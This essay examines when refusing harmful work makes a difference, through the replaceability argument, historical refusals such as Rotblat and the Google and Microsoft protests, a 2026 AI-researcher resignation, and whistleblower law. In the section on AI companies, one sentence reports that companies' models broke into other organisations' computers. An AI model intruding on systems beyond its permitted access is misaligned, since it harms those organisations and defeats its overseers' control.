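Joint refusal achieves less per person than refusing alone if the only difference is the number of people. Suppose the project needs five specialists and stops if any post stays empty. If all five refuse and each is 90 per cent likely to be replaced, the chance of filling every post is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The five together prevent about 44 units, three times as much as one person. Joint refusal is more effective when it also makes substitutes scarcer, because candidates hear why the posts are empty. If the chance of filling each post falls to 70 per cent, the chance of filling all five falls to 17 per cent and the refusal prevents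 84 units.

The calculation can also count against refusing, because a careful engineer may have been limiting the damage. If her replacement would do 110 units of harm, her departure prevents only one unit, and if the replacement would do more than about 111, her departure makes things worse. The possibility that she limits harm by staying is the best version of the replaceability argument, but people who want to keep a well-paid job have a motive to believe it applies to them.

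Chiodo also tests the argument with logic. To claim that somebody else will do the work if an engineer refuses is equivalent to claiming that she will do it if everybody else refuses, and nobody would accept the second claim about building a nuclear bomb. The equivalence shows that the speaker has assumed the work will get done whatever happens. But a manager who uses the argument is usually making a prediction about the job market, and such predictions are often right. A better reply is that the prediction partly depends on how many people believe it. If ten qualified engineers all take the job because each expects the others to, the employer's prediction comes true only because they believed it.

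Defenders of conscience object to this calculation because it treats harm an engineer does the same as harm she fails to prevent. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. George should accept if only the total harm matters. Williams thought this reasoning ignored each person's special responsibility for what he himself does. On this view, an engineer who refuses avoids complicity in all 100 units of harm, however many a substitute goes on to cause.

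This answers what she may do, but it does less for the people the project harms, who will suffer 85.5 units on average either way. Complicity is a reason for her not to do the work herself, and she can use the sum to decide whether to do something else as well, such as warning somebody. The valve report calls for both. Leaving out a failed run takes no rare skill, so if she only declines to write the report, a colleague will probably finish it that afternoon. The customer benefits only if her refusal makes the colleague or the manager reconsider, or if somebody tells him about the failed run.

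### Rotblat, Google and Microsoft

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atom bomb, in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build one first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, and he left. He is often described as the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, and a box of his papers disappeared on his journey home. He agreed to hide his real reason for leaving from his colleagues and to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland and would not survive the war.

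Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the Americans tested in July 1945 and dropped on Hiroshima that August. He was one of many capable scientists on the project, and because he kept his reasons to himself, his refusal couldn't influence anyone who stayed. His later influence came from speaking openly. He moved into medical physics, helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. His refusal made that career possible, but it wasn't necessary for campaigning against nuclear weapons, which people who had stayed until the end also did.

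In 2018 Google staff learned that the company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them, roughly one in twenty employees, signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said that it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

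The protest against Project Maven changed Google's conduct for several years, and most of the people involved suffered little for it. It didn't stop the project, which continued with other contractors, notably the data company Palantir. The change at Google didn't last either. After sit-ins in April 2024 over Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, the company dismissed about 50 people, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. An employer can give up a small contract without much difficulty, and it can dismiss 50 people for occupying an office more easily than 4,000 for signing a letter.

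Microsoft employees protested in 2025 against the company's contracts with the Israeli military. In April two of them interrupted its fiftieth anniversary celebration, and both lost their jobs. In May Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. In August the Guardian, working with Israeli and Palestinian journalists, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Later that month protesters occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed four workers over protests on its premises. In September Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services, but its other work for the Israeli military continued.

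Smith credited the Guardian's reporting with prompting the review that led to this decision. The journalists had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so insiders probably achieved more by supplying facts than by disrupting events. The protests may still have made the facts harder to ignore, since the company had already spent months defending the contracts to its staff. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to another provider, so a company that refuses work may be as replaceable as an individual worker who does.

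One person can sometimes have as much leverage as a group. In 2019 Seth Vargo, a former employee of the software company Chef, learned that it was working for the American immigration authorities. As LeadDev recounts, he immediately withdrew code he had written that worked with Chef's products. This disrupted some of Chef's customers, and within days the company said it would let its immigration contracts lapse. Vargo was unusual among engineers in being both hard to replace and safe from dismissal, since he no longer worked at Chef.

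These cases are consistent with the laboratory evidence that two refusing colleagues influence people more than one does. But three famous protests can't establish how often group refusal works, because newspapers report on petitions with 4,000 signatures and pay little attention to those with 12. Only two of the respondents in Widder and colleagues' study mentioned unions, and one of them had tried to organise his colleagues and ended up doing it alone.

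### Objections at AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) revealed in *Scoop* that he gave up his equity to leave, and Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that it would have vested two months later. The resignation probably cost him a lot of money, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

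When an Anthropic researcher resigned, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and grew further when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation led three senators from opposite ends of the debate to support the same bill.

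It is harder to tell what Coxon changed inside the companies. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow down automated AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI had also taken steps to pause some work before he left, after their models broke into other organisations' computers. According to Nolan, OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Congress had still not passed any of the main bills on advanced AI by 4 December. Coxon's resignation mostly brought publicity, and it brought more because people who stayed were willing to confirm what he said.

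The companies defend themselves by applying the replaceability argument to an entire laboratory. Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but believe that no rival would be as responsible, so they had better get there first. If rivals would do much more harm, stopping would make things worse, as in the table's row with the careless substitute. But nobody has measured how much more harm rivals would do, and every company in the race can make the same claim about the others.

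People who object without resigning keep their income and access to information, though objecting is not always safe. Timnit Gebru's job co-leading Google's ethical AI team ended in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru said Google fired her, while Google said she resigned.

### How often employers retaliate

The best-known figures concern people who report wrongdoing. In a 2021 report, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research body, found that 79 per cent of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44 per cent three years earlier. Employers' attitudes are unlikely to have changed that much so quickly, and the pandemic or a change in how people understood the question may account for some of the rise. Even the lower figure is high enough to make a sensible person hesitate to report.

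The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees did so in 17 per cent of cases, more often than auditors or the stock market regulator. Among employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These people had exposed large frauds, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens to an engineer who questions a test report in a meeting.

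Hardly anyone counts retaliation against people who merely refuse. An employer can give a refuser dull projects or a lukewarm reference without leaving a record, and a refuser who resigns first will not appear in the figures. A count of dismissals would also miss the aid worker whose director told him his career was over, because he was never fired.

### What the law protects

American protection for whistleblowers has grown since the 1970s, mostly through laws that each cover one subject. Nader's account in Scientific American begins with a 1978 board that hears federal employees' complaints and goes on to the False Claims Act of 1986, which lets people who expose fraud against the government share in the money recovered. He puts the total recovered at more than $60 billion. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. No general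 federal law protects private-sector employees who speak up.

A few laws also cover refusal. Since 2008, companies that make consumer products have been barred from punishing an employee for refusing a task she reasonably believes would break product-safety law. A similar rule has covered car makers since 2012, about forty years after Gioia's colleagues at Ford could have used it. California protects employees in any industry who refuse to take part in breaking the law. In each case the task has to be unlawful, or the employee must have good reason to think so. These laws don't protect an engineer who turns down a legal weapons contract on moral grounds, and they would not have protected Francine.

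The valve engineer's legal protection would depend on details that have little to do with ethics. If the valve goes into home boilers and the misleading report hides a safety violation, the 2008 law might cover her. If the customer is a government agency, the False Claims Act might. If the customer is a private factory, she would have to rely on whatever protection her state offers.

Legal rights are also hard to use. The law professor Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of the Sarbanes–Oxley whistleblower protections, only 3.6 per cent of employees won at the initial stage and 6.5 per cent of those who appealed won on appeal. Some of the claims were no doubt weak, but a worker who must go without a salary while she waits for a decision might reasonably put little trust in a law under which so few people win.

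Staff at AI companies face an additional problem because much of what worries them is not illegal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that this made ordinary whistleblower protections inadequate. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it would not enforce agreements that threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the 13, had refused to sign one.

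California has since gone furthest to meet this concern. Since January 2026 a state law, SB 53, has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if the company has broken no law. The danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, such as an event that could kill more than 50 people. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law does not protect employees who refuse to work. It covers only those whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and only reports to managers, certain colleagues, the state's attorney general or federal authorities. Coxon worked on training models and made his case on social media, so he would probably have met neither condition.

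In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they too depend mainly on a suspected breach. Britain's 1998 law protects workers who disclose a danger to health and safety even if no one has broken the law, which would suit the valve engineer. In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

American law on collective action has a similar gap. It protects employees who act together over their pay and conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It is much more doubtful that it protects protests about what a customer does with the product, such as those by Google and Microsoft staff.

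### Better consciences or better protection

For people who already recognise a wrong, the evidence favours better protection. The engineers in these surveys could say what was wrong, often in detail, and they named money, visas and managers as the obstacles. Dyck and colleagues' findings also support this. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often offers them a share of the money, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but stronger consciences among its staff are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

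Better protection would do little for people who don't notice a problem, and surveys about ethical concerns mostly miss them. Gioia faced no threat when he filed the photographs of the burned-out Pinto, and a whistleblower law wouldn't have helped because he saw nothing to report. Goldenkoff and Cech's survey suggests that training may help people notice problems, and employers can also ask for a dissenting view before they decide.

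Protecting refusal also has a drawback. *Shaping AI from within* (Selling and Strimling, 2026) finds that AI developers' values differ significantly from the public's, so a right to refuse any task on moral grounds would give a small, unrepresentative group more say over what everyone else gets. This is Florman's objection to engineers who withhold their skills from lawful projects. The objection is weaker against protecting disclosure, which gives the public and its representatives the facts and leaves the decision to them. It is also weak against letting one person change projects. One respondent in Widder and colleagues' study worked at a company that didn't require anyone to work on military software, and the company apparently kept operating.

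Protection doesn't guarantee that a refusal will achieve anything. Francine kept her job, but the contractor did the work she had refused. Boisjoly's employer let him object for as long as he liked but overruled him. Refusals seem to have achieved most when people who could not easily be ignored learned the reasons for them, as Google's managers did from 4,000 staff and Microsoft's did from a newspaper. Chiodo advises colleagues to agree in advance what they won't work on, and to save money and join a union before they need either, because a group formed after the order arrives is usually too late.

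An employer could immediately adopt a simpler rule requiring that anyone who takes over a task a colleague has refused receive that colleague's reasons in writing. The manager could still give the valve report to somebody else, but that person would know about the twelfth run, and so would anyone who later asked who had left it out of the report.
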